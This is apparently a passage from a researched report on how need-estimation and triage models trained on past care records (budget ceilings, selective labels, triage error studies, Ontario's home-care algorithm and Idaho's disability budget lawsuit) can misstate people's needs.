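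This result only partly supports the ceiling example, because the main cause of the spiral is passengers switching to cheap tickets, and it can occur even when the airline counts the full-fare customers it turned away. Something similar may happen in care. A client who gets too few paid hours may rely on a daughter for the rest, and the next assessor may record less need for paid care because the daughter is helping.

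Treating capped demand as a minimum can prevent the spiral. Eren and Maglaras's method records demand for a sold-out flight as "50 or more" rather than 50. If the forecast is too low, flights sell out too often, and each sellout pushes the forecast back up. They prove that the number of protected seats settles at the best level. The method learns the pattern of demand only below that level, which is enough for an airline, but an agency could not use it to find out how much care its neediest clients require.

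### Repair by censored regression

Tobit regression applies the "50 or more" idea to individuals. The economist James Tobin developed it in 1958 for household spending on durable goods, where the records stop at a floor of zero. For care hours the limit is a ceiling. The method assumes that each person's need equals a predicted value m, calculated from their characteristics, plus random variation that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then treats the two kinds of record differently:

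uncapped record (Y < c): likelihood = (1/σ) × φ((Y − m)/σ)

capped record (Y = c): likelihood = 1 − Φ((c − m)/σ)

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The first line measures how well the prediction fits an exact figure. The second is the probability that need is at or above the ceiling. Software multiplies these likelihoods across everyone in the data and searches for the coefficients and σ that maximize the product. *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) gives the likelihood for data with both a floor and a ceiling.

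Suppose σ is 5 hours and a client's file shows the ceiling of 20 hours. The chance that the client needs 20 hours or more is 16% if the predicted need is 15 and 84% if it is 25, so the capped record is about five times as likely under the higher prediction. Ordinary regression would treat the 20 as exact and rate the two predictions equally good, since each is 5 hours away.

Fitting a bell curve this way to the files of town B gives an average need of 19.4 hours, far closer to the true 20 than the recorded 15, even though needs in town B don't follow a bell curve. But towns A and C have identical files, so they get the same estimate, which is 3.9 hours too high for A and 10.6 too low for C. The method infers need above the ceiling entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The documentation for *QuantileMix* (2026), a software package that includes a Tobit model, warns that a successful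 fit does not establish that the assumptions hold.

Tobit regression also requires the analyst to know which records hit a ceiling and what that ceiling was. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (2025), a dataset on fresh food sales, marks the hours when each product was out of stock, so analysts can estimate demand for those hours and use actual sales for the rest. But ceilings in care can be informal. If caseworkers stop asking for more than 14 hours because a panel always refuses, an analyst who knows only about the official limit of 20 will treat all those 14-hour records as true needs.

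These methods also typically assume that ceilings and needs are unrelated among people with the same recorded characteristics, according to *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024). If poor districts have both tighter budgets and needs that the forms miss, the assumption fails and the corrected estimates will still tend to be too low. The estimates will tend to be too high if managers get higher ceilings for people they know to be in difficulty.

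People who reach a budget limit in one service may also turn up in another service's records. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (2025) models how unmet demand moves between similar services, using data on shop sales, shared bicycles and electric car charging. A charging station near a full one gets more use than its own demand would produce. Similarly, a shortage of home care could increase the recorded use of a nearby day center, and a model trained on those records would overstate the need for day care.

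Correcting a model for a budget ceiling can make it look less accurate when developers test it against past records, even if the correction works. Some of the corrected model's estimates exceed the ceiling, but the recorded amounts never do.

### Repair by heavier penalties for underestimates

Another approach leaves the records alone and changes what counts as a costly mistake. Developers normally fit models so that an hour too few costs as much as an hour too many. The quantile loss, also called the tilted loss, makes the two unequal. For an estimate q, a record Y and a chosen number θ between 0 and 1,

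loss = θ × (Y − q) if Y is at or above q

loss = (1 − θ) × (q − Y) if Y is below q

With θ at 0.75, each hour of underestimation adds three times as much to the loss as an hour of overestimation. The estimate that minimizes the total loss is then the 75th percentile, the value that three quarters of the records do not exceed.

Applied to the true needs in town B, this gives 30 hours. Applied to the files, it gives 20. Hüttel, Peled and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Censored Mobility Demand through Censored Quantile Regression Neural Networks*, state the general rule for records with a floor. For records with a ceiling it becomes

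θ-quantile of min(N, c) = the smaller of c and the θ-quantile of N

Raising θ to 0.99 still leaves the estimate at 20 hours, although the 99th percentile of need is 39.6, because no record lies above 20 and any higher estimate would only add to the loss. A heavier penalty can correct a model that underestimates the records, but it can't recover need that was never recorded.

It can also hide the error from an audit that checks only the overall average. If the model now gives everyone in town B 20 hours, the average signed error is zero, because average need is 20. But the half who need less get 10 hours too many on average, and the half who need more still get 10 too few.

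Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, show exactly where the limit lies. The best amount of stock depends on the cost of running short relative to the cost of having too much:

critical share = cost of a unit short / (cost of a unit short + cost of a unit left over)

A planner can be sure of learning the best amount from capped records only if the share of demand below the highest past ceiling is at least the share that the best amount would cover. Otherwise, some loss remains even with infinitely many records, unless that ceiling was also the most anyone could need to stock. In town B, half of all needs fall below the 20-hour ceiling, so the records are sufficient only for an agency that considers a missing hour no worse than a surplus one, a view that most people who care about underprovision would reject.

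Hssaine and Sinclair also calculate the safest choice when the records are insufficient. If a missing hour is three times as bad as a surplus one, and the agency knows that the right figure can't exceed 40, the safest single figure for town B is 30 hours. This is above the ceiling only because the agency supplied the limit of 40, which isn't in its files.

Hüttel and colleagues use a version of quantile regression designed for capped records. It compares each record with the estimate or the ceiling, whichever is lower, so estimates above the ceiling carry no extra penalty. The model can then extend a pattern from people with lower needs. If each extra difficulty with washing or dressing adds three hours below the ceiling, the model may add three hours for each one above it as well. This avoids Tobit's bell curve, but the analyst still has to trust that the pattern continues.

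### When greater accuracy widens gaps

Both repairs aim to get the amounts right. When a model is used to rank people instead, Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that greater accuracy can itself widen the gap between groups if places are very scarce. Selection by an imprecise score is almost random, which gives members of a lower-scoring group some chance of a place. That chance shrinks as the score gets more precise.

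Their model has two groups whose true risk, Z, follows bell curves of equal width, with group A's average higher by a gap Δ. The algorithm's score is a mixture of true risk and noise:

score = ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The number ρ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Everyone with a score above a cutoff t gets a place. Let D be group A's chance of a place divided by group B's. As places become extremely scarce and t rises,

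ln D ≈ t × ρ × Δ + a term that stays bounded

The ratio D grows exponentially with the product of scarcity and accuracy. The researchers checked this with a simulated population of 20,000, split equally between the groups, with a gap of 0.5. The table gives their results for a score without noise.

| Share of people served | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.4% | 92.6% | 1.05 | 4.8 points |
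| 45% | 54.8% | 35.2% | 1.56 | 19.6 points |
| 5% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 2.8 | 4.8 points |

By the same formula, if there are places for 5% of people and the score has a ρ of only 0.5, about 6.3% of group A and 3.7% of group B would get a place, a ratio of 1.7.

The choice of the ratio matters because the difference in percentage points is the same at 5% as at 95%. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that when nobody has much chance, people notice how the few places are distributed. That is reasonable, but readers should see both figures.

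They also tested the idea on two real datasets. In the first, they scored 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency by having a language model read case notes. With places for 5% of the families, the ranking selected 9.1% of those served by inner-city teams and 3.2% of the others. In the second, they scored 135,482 US breast cancer patients by predicted risk of death, and the ranking selected 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients. Black patients in the data were also about twice as likely to die of the disease within five years, so in this case the widening gap meant more help for the group in greater danger.

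The experiments are weaker evidence about accuracy than about scarcity, because the researchers added noise to one set of scores instead of building better and worse models. Adding noise shows what happens when a ranking becomes less precise. The formula also assumes extreme scarcity and two groups, with equal variation within each and equal accuracy for both.

If the score measures need, the noise helps group B only by passing over people with greater needs. The argument is stronger when the gap between the groups comes from the records. For example, two equally large towns might both have needs spread evenly from 0 to 40 hours, with a ceiling of 20 hours in the first town and 15 in the second. If there were places for a quarter of the combined population, a model that predicted the recorded hours perfectly would give them all to the first town. A noisier model would give some places to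 people from the second town.

Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies report the ratio at several levels of supply and accuracy before they adopt a ranking tool. If the ratio rises steeply, agencies could group people into broad bands and hold a lottery within each band, or pay for more places. An earlier paper, *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026), compares strict ranking with a rule that reserves a fixed share of places for each category of people. Under strict ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as places run out. Reserved shares keep every category from being shut out, but someone has to set the size of each share, and a share based on past provision would carry the old ceiling forward.

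## Triage and staffing scores built from care already given

Good care can hide need as much as a budget ceiling can. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive.

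Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with intensive care and one without, but the file can hold only one of them:

recorded outcome = outcome with intensive care, if the patient received it

recorded outcome = outcome without intensive care, if not

Suppose 20 of every 100 asthma patients would die without intensive care and 5 would die with it, while 11 of every 100 other patients die. If every asthma patient gets intensive care, an accurate model gives them a 5% risk and ranks them below everyone else. But the risk that matters for deciding whether to admit them is the 20% they face without intensive care. No patient in this example lacked care, so an audit that checked only for rationing would find nothing wrong.

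The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings the researchers could not read. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of giving a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs, but they rejected the networks because a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, it might have learned to send pregnant women home. Logistic regression made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could see it and correct it by changing a single weight.

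Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of model to 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up separate contributions from 46 characteristics and a few pairs of them, and shows each contribution as a graph that an expert can edit. It scored 0.857, a little better than logistic regression's 0.843. It too treated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

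Editing the graph only partly fixes the problem. Deleting the asthma term stops the model from wrongly lowering asthma patients' predicted risk, but the model then doesn't account for the greater danger they face. Making the term positive requires someone to decide how much risk to add, and the records give little basis for that decision because they include few asthma patients who went without intensive care. An expert also has to recognize that the pattern is wrong, which is easier for asthma than for a combination of laboratory results.

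In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana describes the unedited model as correct for insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the treatment they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone instead wants to know what will happen without that treatment.

The choice of label can also reverse the error. A model trained on the same patients to predict intensive care instead of death would have given patients with asthma higher scores. The emergency triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe relies largely on such labels, including admission and intensive care. These labels record treatment, which a patient can receive only if the hospital has room.

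### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective labels problem arises when data contain outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model trained on their outcomes may be wrong about the people judges keep in jail.

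Emergency departments have the same difficulty, because they learn how patients fare at home only from the patients they send home. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients whose files show the same age, complaint and vital signs, doctors discharge 60 who seem well, and 3 of them become seriously ill. Doctors admit the other 40 because they look gray and confused, which nobody records in the file. If those 40 had gone home, 16 would have become seriously ill.

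risk among discharged patients = 3/60 = 5%

risk if everyone went home = (3 + 16)/100 = 19%

A model trained on the discharged patients would give all 100 a risk of 5%. That estimate would pass any test on past discharges but would be dangerously low for the 40 patients whom doctors had good reason to keep.

These models can also overestimate need. If a benefits agency sees the cost of care only for applicants it approves, and it approves the neediest, a model trained on those costs will overestimate the needs of the people it refused. If staff decide for reasons unrelated to need, the missing outcomes cause little error. A shortage of beds can help an analyst, because on full days doctors may send home some patients they would otherwise have admitted, and the analyst can see how those patients fare without admission.

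### Free beds and crowded waiting rooms

Hospitals differ in how much admission depends on free beds. Blom, Jonsson and colleagues (2014) studied 118,668 emergency visits to Helsingborg General Hospital in southern Sweden in *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department*. Doctors admitted 31.5% of patients when bed occupancy was below 95%, and 28.7% when it was above 105%. After adjustment for age, complaint, urgency and other factors, the odds of admission were 26% lower at the higher occupancy level.

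Blom and colleagues offer two interpretations. When the hospital was full, doctors may have sent home people who would have benefited from a bed, in which case a model trained on admissions underestimates need. Or, when it had room, they may have admitted people who could safely have gone home, in which case the model overestimates need. The admission figures fit both interpretations equally well. Blom and colleagues suggest looking at unplanned return visits, which should rise after full days if doctors are sending home people who need a bed.

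Even under the first interpretation, the average effect on a model might be small. The hospital admitted 30.9% of patients over the whole period, only 0.6 percentage points below the rate when it had the most room. However, the adjusted differences were larger than the raw ones.

Admissions do not fall at every hospital as beds fill up. *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* (Tolestam Heyman, Engström and colleagues, 2020) found no such fall in 89,503 visits to two other Swedish hospitals. Average occupancy there was 87.1%, compared with 94.9% in Helsingborg, so these hospitals may rarely have been full enough for doctors to change their decisions. A developer would have to check each hospital separately. Intensive care is also worth checking separately, because it is often close to full. In *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient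 Outcomes*, a study of 15 California hospitals, a third of the patients admitted through emergency departments to a medical service arrived when more than 90% of intensive care beds were occupied.

Crowding in an emergency department seems to push decisions the other way. *The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* covers 65,065 visits to a US teaching hospital in 2012. Each additional patient in the department was associated with 1.1% higher odds that a nurse would assign the next arrival a high-urgency level. For a typical case, a young woman with abdominal pain, the estimated chance of a high-urgency level rose by about half, and the chance of admission by about a quarter, as the department went from 25 patients to 75.

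*The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found something similar among 73,776 adults at a Korean hospital. The odds of admission were 28% higher in the most crowded periods than in the least crowded. The increase was largest for patients in the least urgent of five triage levels, whose odds nearly doubled. The odds did not clearly change for patients in the two most urgent levels. Overloaded doctors may find it quicker to admit a borderline patient than to arrange a safe discharge. Triage manuals also warn nurses against "triage drift", which means adjusting a patient's level to how busy the department is.

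Crowding may not have caused all of this, because very ill patients stay longer and help fill a department, and the US study did not adjust for vital signs. But if nurses assign higher urgency levels when they are busy, a model trained on those levels will overstate urgency.

### Errors in emergency triage

Nurses in a large US study also overestimated urgency far more often than they underestimated it. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. More than 70% of US emergency departments use the index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nurses rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were (under-triage) and 28.9% as more urgent (over-triage). Sax and colleagues also counted only the errors most likely to matter,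 such as assigning level 3 to a patient who went home without any of the tests or treatments the index counts. By that stricter count, nurses under-triaged 1.1% of patients and over-triaged 7%.

By contrast, nurses under-triaged 60.9% of the sickest patients, those who had a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival. They put most of these under-triaged patients in level 2, but put 14.1% of the whole group in level 3 or a less urgent level. Under-triage is the only possible error in this group, because level 1 is the most urgent level. Even so, a hospital that responded to the overall figures by lowering every patient's urgency would make more of the errors most likely to kill someone.

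Sax and colleagues judged each level by the care that followed. Their "resources" are types of test or treatment, such as blood tests, scans and intravenous drugs, and their "critical interventions" include ventilation, certain emergency drugs and intensive care. In slightly simplified form, the rules were:

| Level the nurse chose | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
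|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | A lifesaving intervention within an hour | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Any critical intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, a listed intervention or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, a listed intervention or admission | (not possible) |

These rules let researchers check millions of visits, but they use care given as a stand-in for urgency. If a level 3 patient needed a scan and blood tests but a busy doctor ordered neither, the study would count the nurse's correct decision as over-triage. If a doctor ordered two unnecessary tests for a patient who belonged in level 5, the study would count a level 3 rating as correct. Bed availability can also change the result. A level 2 patient who reached intensive care within an hour would count as under-triaged,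 but could count as correctly triaged if no bed came free until the second hour.

The researchers checked the rules against clinicians' judgment. Pairs of reviewers read 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the computed result, and agreed with it 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the software applied the definitions sensibly, but weaker evidence of what care patients should have received, because the reviewers were reading the records of the same visits. The study also left out people who went home before a clinician saw them.

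After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage than White patients. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients with the same illness, the rules would understate their risk of under-triage and overstate their risk of over-triage. A model trained to predict the "correct" levels would then learn to assign these patients less urgent levels, and the hospital could describe this as reducing over-triage.

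The direction of error is less clear for automated triage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. Over-triage was more common than under-triage in the study with the highest under-triage rate (29% against 17.2%), but less common in a study of 126 assessments (8% against 11%). The ranges are hard to compare because the studies defined the errors differently, and the study that reported 2% may have counted only under-triage that could cause harm. No study reported a serious injury due to the tools. In one study, 53% of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool may have been too cautious, or people who needed help may have stayed at home.

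Recent tests of chatbots mostly use doctors' judgment as the standard, which avoids defining urgency by the care that followed. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o assigned the same level as physicians for 76.1% of children, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47% for Grok 3. Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones. An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish under-triage from over-triage, so a hospital choosing a tool needs the rate of each as well, preferably for each level of urgency. The choice of patients matters just as much. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians on 138 patients in Riyadh but excluded anyone who needed immediate resuscitation, so it cannot show whether the tool underestimates the needs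 of patients in the greatest danger.

### Minutes that nurses had to give

Models of nursing workload are often trained on records of nurses' time, either from nurses' own logs, as in Zürich, or from studies in which observers time each task. Both record only the care that staff had time to give. Suppose three nurses work an eight-hour shift, a total of 1,440 minutes, on a ward whose patients need 1,700 minutes of care. Even an accurate record cannot exceed 1,440 minutes, so it omits the other 260, which were perhaps needed for turning a patient in bed or explaining a new drug. A model trained on such shifts will predict about 1,440 minutes, and the manager will send three nurses. The next log will then show about 1,440 minutes again, which will make the forecast look accurate.

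The nursing time available on a ward limits the total care its records can show, but the effect on individual patients may vary widely. If one patient has a crisis, a nurse may give that patient all the time they need by taking it from others who are quiet and stable. A model trained on these records would then estimate need correctly for patients in crisis but learn that quiet patients need very little care.

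Time records can also overstate need. On a quiet shift, nurses may take longer over each task or stay to talk, and a model could count the extra minutes as needed care. Errors in either direction also matter for benefits, because Japan's care categories are based on a 1995 time study. Estimates of the care people need may still be too low today if the carers in that study were short of time, or too high if they had time to spare.

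Instead of timing care, researchers can ask nurses how much care each patient requires. When a model's estimates fall below the nurses' ratings, as they did for higher workloads in Meredith and colleagues' study, the model or the nurses may be wrong. Surveys by nurses' unions cannot settle the disagreement, and the unions have an interest in the answer because they bargain over staffing. Time studies on shifts with enough staff, combined with a record of every task left undone, would be better evidence.

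### People who never reach a service

A person who never comes into contact with any service can be missing from the label completely. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, tenants facing eviction can call a helpline to request rent assistance, and the county considers them in the order they applied. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, built a model to find the tenants most likely to become homeless, whether or not they had called. Each month it scores everyone with a recent eviction case who is not already homeless and lists the 100 at highest risk, which is the number the county can help.

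The model is trained to predict whether a person will use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within the next 12 months. In tests on past data, about 20 of the 100 people on each list went on to use those services, compared with 2 on a random list and 15 on a list of the people with the most recent spells of homelessness. The model also flagged 28% of the people who used the services without first asking for or receiving rent assistance, which is an advantage over waiting for people to call.

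But the label leaves out anyone who loses a home and then sleeps in a car, on the street or on a friend's couch without using a service. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the gap is modest in their county, because any 12-month period includes a winter, when people are more likely to seek shelter, and because a one-day count found 83% of homeless people in shelters. They expect a larger gap in warmer places, such as Los Angeles. Their argument is reasonable for people living on the street but weaker for people staying with friends, whom a one-day count could easily miss.

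The model finds 55% of the people who use the services after an earlier spell of homelessness, but only 4% of those who become homeless for the first time. About half of the people who become homeless are in the second group. The difference arises because the model relies heavily on past contact with services. Its most useful input is the time since a person's last spell of homelessness, which is blank for someone who has never been homeless. The missing label does not explain the difference, because both percentages cover only people who did reach a service. The model is therefore unlikely to select a person who has never used a service and never will, and the mistake will not show up in any test.

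Using the list in place of the helpline could also change who gets help. In one group of tenants from 2021, more than 80% of those who received rent assistance had never been homeless. The 100 tenants the model chose from the same group were 31 times as likely as other tenants to have been homeless. Those 100 may well be in greater danger, but the figures come from a label and inputs that both favor people already known to services.

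Fairness checks also miss people who needed services but never used them. Among people who went on to use services, the two best types of model found a larger share of Black people than of White people, by ratios of 1.34 and 1.14, and a slightly smaller share of women than of men. If women who lose their homes more often stay with relatives than in shelters, the true gap between women and men is wider than the measured one.

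Help that works can hide need here too, as intensive care did for asthma patients. From September 2022, the researchers ran the model for a year without letting it affect any decisions. Of the 100 people it listed, 22 used homelessness services. Twelve of the 100 had received rent assistance through the usual process, and 8 of those 12 did not later use the services. The assistance may have kept some of these 8 people housed, in which case the model was right about them and they were wrongly counted as errors. If it did so for all 8, the model's true score was 30 out of 100. The researchers were planning a randomized trial to measure how much the assistance helps.

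## Home-care hours and disability budgets built from past awards

Many agencies that pay for home care or disability support use a formula to turn a person's assessment into weekly hours or a yearly budget. If the formula underestimates need, people get less support than they need. The easiest data to build such a formula from are the agency's own records of past awards. The best-documented example comes from Ontario, Canada.

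### Ontario's Personal Support Algorithm

Ontario pays for personal support, which is help at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. In the mid-2010s, 14 regional bodies ran the service, and each decided in its own way who qualified and for how many hours. Two people with the same needs could receive very different amounts of help, and one might receive none. Clinical leads from seven regions worked with researchers on a common standard, the Personal Support Algorithm.

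Sinn, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Derivation and validation of the Personal Support Algorithm*, linked the 2013 assessments of 128,169 home-care clients to the bills for their care over the next 12 weeks. The label was the average number of hours billed per week. The researchers used hours to stand in for need because care coordinators use their expertise to judge need when they allocate hours. But because coordinators, as the researchers noted, also judge each patient in relation to other patients and "in the context of available resources", the label reflects the budget as well as need.

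The algorithm is a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts people into groups that received similar hours. The first question is whether the person has any difficulty making everyday decisions or needs help with tasks such as bathing or walking. Later questions cover the severity of these difficulties, incontinence, unstable health and the distress of family caregivers. The working group tried about 20 trees, chose one with 25 end points and merged those end points into six groups.

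| Group | Share of clients | Average weekly hours billed | Median | Range for the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |
| 2 | 45.5% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| 3 | 28.2% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.9–6.7 |
| 4 | 7.6% | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.7–10.2 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 8.4 | 7.0 | 3.5–13.1 |
| 6 | 5.7% | 11.2 | 12.0 | 6.3–14.8 |

Before rounding, the average for group 6 was 32 times the average for group 1. The ratio is large partly because most people in group 1 received no hours. Group 6 received only about five times as much as group 2, which contains nearly half of all clients. The ratio of the top group to the bottom one ranged from 15 to 84 across the regions.

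The groups explained 30.8% of the variation in billed hours, which Sinn and colleagues consider good for home care, where comparable systems explain 17% to 33%. The rest of the variation reflects factors such as family help, clients' preferences, local rules and needs that the assessment missed. A higher percentage would have shown only that the groups matched billed hours more closely.

Ontario law also limited most clients to 90 hours in 30 days after the first month, or 21 hours a week. Few clients were near that limit, since three quarters of even the neediest group received less than 15 hours a week. Regional budgets and waiting lists probably reduced hours more than the law did, and they are harder to correct for because the files don't record them as limits. The researchers also excluded the 1% of clients with the most hours because they thought exceptional circumstances probably explained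 those awards. The fitted groups therefore reflect little of what the province gave in its most demanding cases.

Many clients also had paid help that the province did not bill. Assessors recorded an average of 6.1 hours of paid help from any source over the previous week, compared with 4.1 hours in the bills. The two figures cover different weeks, and the first relies on people's memory. But if some families bought extra help because the public hours were too few, the label left out that part of their need.

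The working group then used allocations from 2014/15 to set suggested hours for the six groups. It first excluded people on waiting lists who had received nothing. It also excluded people in groups 3 to 6 with no hours, because it judged that most of them had gone without for reasons other than lack of need. These exclusions were sensible, but they did not correct for people who had received too few hours. If someone needed ten hours and received three, the calculation still used three. The median for each group became the center of the suggested range, and coordinators were to go below the 20th percentile or above the 80th only in exceptional cases. The explicit aim was to draw awards toward the middle, so if a whole group had been getting too little, those inadequate hours would become the standard.

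### Whether coordinators' agreement validates need

In June and July 2015, 28 care coordinators in six regions tried the algorithm on 276 real cases. They assessed each client and set the hours as usual, without seeing the algorithm's result. Within a day of finishing each plan, they received the suggested range and answered questions about it. Their awards fell within the range in 246 cases (89%), and they said the suggested hours were clinically appropriate for the client's needs in 257 cases (93%).

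Hiding the result was good design because it kept the algorithm from influencing the awards. But the coordinators worked in the same system as the colleagues whose past decisions had supplied the label. If both groups were used to giving four hours to someone who needed eight, the algorithm and the coordinators would agree on four. The 89% is therefore good evidence that the algorithm reproduced existing practice, but little evidence of whether that practice met people's needs.

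The 93% comes closer, since the question mentioned needs. But the people answering it had just set the hours, so calling a similar figure too low would have meant criticizing their own decisions. In the discussions afterward, they worried most that some regions might not be able to afford the same median hours as others, which suggests that money already affected what they could award.

The lead researcher later took up this problem in *From Less Invisible to More Transparent* (Sinn, 2019), acknowledging a concern that past averages may not be the "right" amount and so should not serve as a benchmark. To test this, Sinn examined what happened to people who received more or fewer hours than others in the same group, using data on 30,625 clients in one region for up to 15 months after each assessment. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, clients who received fewer hours than the median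 were more likely to move to long-term care or die. Their caregivers were more likely to become distressed and, if already distressed, less likely to recover.

This is better evidence than agreement because it concerns what happened to people rather than what coordinators thought of the hours. It suggests that many clients below the median were getting too little. But a hospital stay reduces a client's billed hours without reducing need, as Sinn and colleagues had pointed out in the earlier paper. People who go into the hospital are also more likely to die or enter long-term care soon afterward, so unless the analysis removed those stays, illness could explain some of the apparent harm from low hours.

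The results also don't show that the median was enough. Awards above it were clearly associated with only one better outcome, a lower chance of moving to a cluster residence among clients whose caregivers were not distressed. But coordinators may give extra hours to people who are worse off than their forms suggest, which would hide the benefit of those hours. Sinn concluded that the suggested ranges mark minimum levels, below which outcomes may worsen. This is more cautious than using the median as a target for everyone.

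Ontario's regions formally adopted the algorithm in 2018 to identify levels of need, but as of Sinn's thesis they had not adopted its associated hours. This avoided the riskiest step, because hours that are too low overall distort amounts more than rankings. Coordinators also kept control of the final award, whereas assessors using Australia's aged-care tool cannot overrule it. Sinn found signs that awards had begun to cluster by 2016/17 as regions moved toward a common standard. Future records will therefore match the algorithm more closely, partly because coordinators have been following it.

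### Idaho's budget tool

Ontario's researchers published their method voluntarily, but much of what is known about Idaho's budget tool comes from a lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The tool set yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who were eligible for institutional care but lived at home or in the community. All were on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes.

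An assessor visited each person, filled in a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet worked by addition:

budget = fixed starting amount + an adjustment for each answer

One plaintiff's budget started at $24,476.75. Her age reduced it by $3,190.68, and her living situation added $8,881.87. For toileting, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support", and each level of help had its own dollar amount. The person being assessed then had to fit a plan of services within the total.

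To build the tool, the state started with 3,512 participants' records for 2009 and 2010. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), it threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong and another 643 because their Medicaid numbers matched nothing in the state's systems. It also discarded records that were incomplete or impossible to believe, including one with a budget of $24 million, and 243 with obviously incomplete totals for paid claims. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, but only 733 were usable because the rest lacked crucial assessment data. As a result, 79% of the original records went unused. The court put the loss at 66%, which matches these counts only if the first 1,300 discarded records are excluded.

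The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. The court answered that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had found. The state's own analyst had also found that one region was substantially underrepresented, apparently because of a change in its record-keeping. This could raise or lower budgets, depending on how people in the region differed from everyone else.

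Totals of paid claims were needed, which implies that the label was what Medicaid had paid for each person. If so, even 3,512 perfect records would have shown only what people received rather than what they needed.

State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants an inadequate budget, but noted that the average participant spent less than the authorized budget. The court saw no contradiction, because hundreds of people can have too little even when the average participant has enough. The ceiling model produced the same pattern, with the error concentrated among people who need the most. But nobody had measured how many budgets were too high, and unspent money could mean either a generous budget or a shortage of workers to hire. The evidence shows that the tool seriously underestimated some people's needs, but not whether its budgets were too low or too high on average.

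Idaho staff used to review budgets set by the tool, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed before the state abolished the process. But people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review, so the share of all budgets that were too low was probably well under 62%.

The court ruled that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of benefits in which they had a property interest, violating their constitutional right to due process. Besides the discarded records, the court's reasons included that the state had not recalculated the tool every year, though it knew it needed to, and had never checked how many people were receiving insufficient budgets. An official testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly, but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the case.

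The appeals process could not make up for these faults. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no rule defined, and they did not explain refusals. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. The state also barred people from using the assessment booklet at hearings, although an error of a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The court ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly, and to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals.

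In a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, Idaho agreed to replace the tool. It chose a new assessment but missed a court deadline of June 2022 because it had decided to delay the launch over conditions attached to federal pandemic funding. The assessment's publisher refused to make the user's manual available to participants, and it stopped working with the state after the court ruled that participants must be able to see the manual in some circumstances. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt but acknowledged that the state had made serious efforts and that the question was close. In January 2026, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the state as "back to square one".

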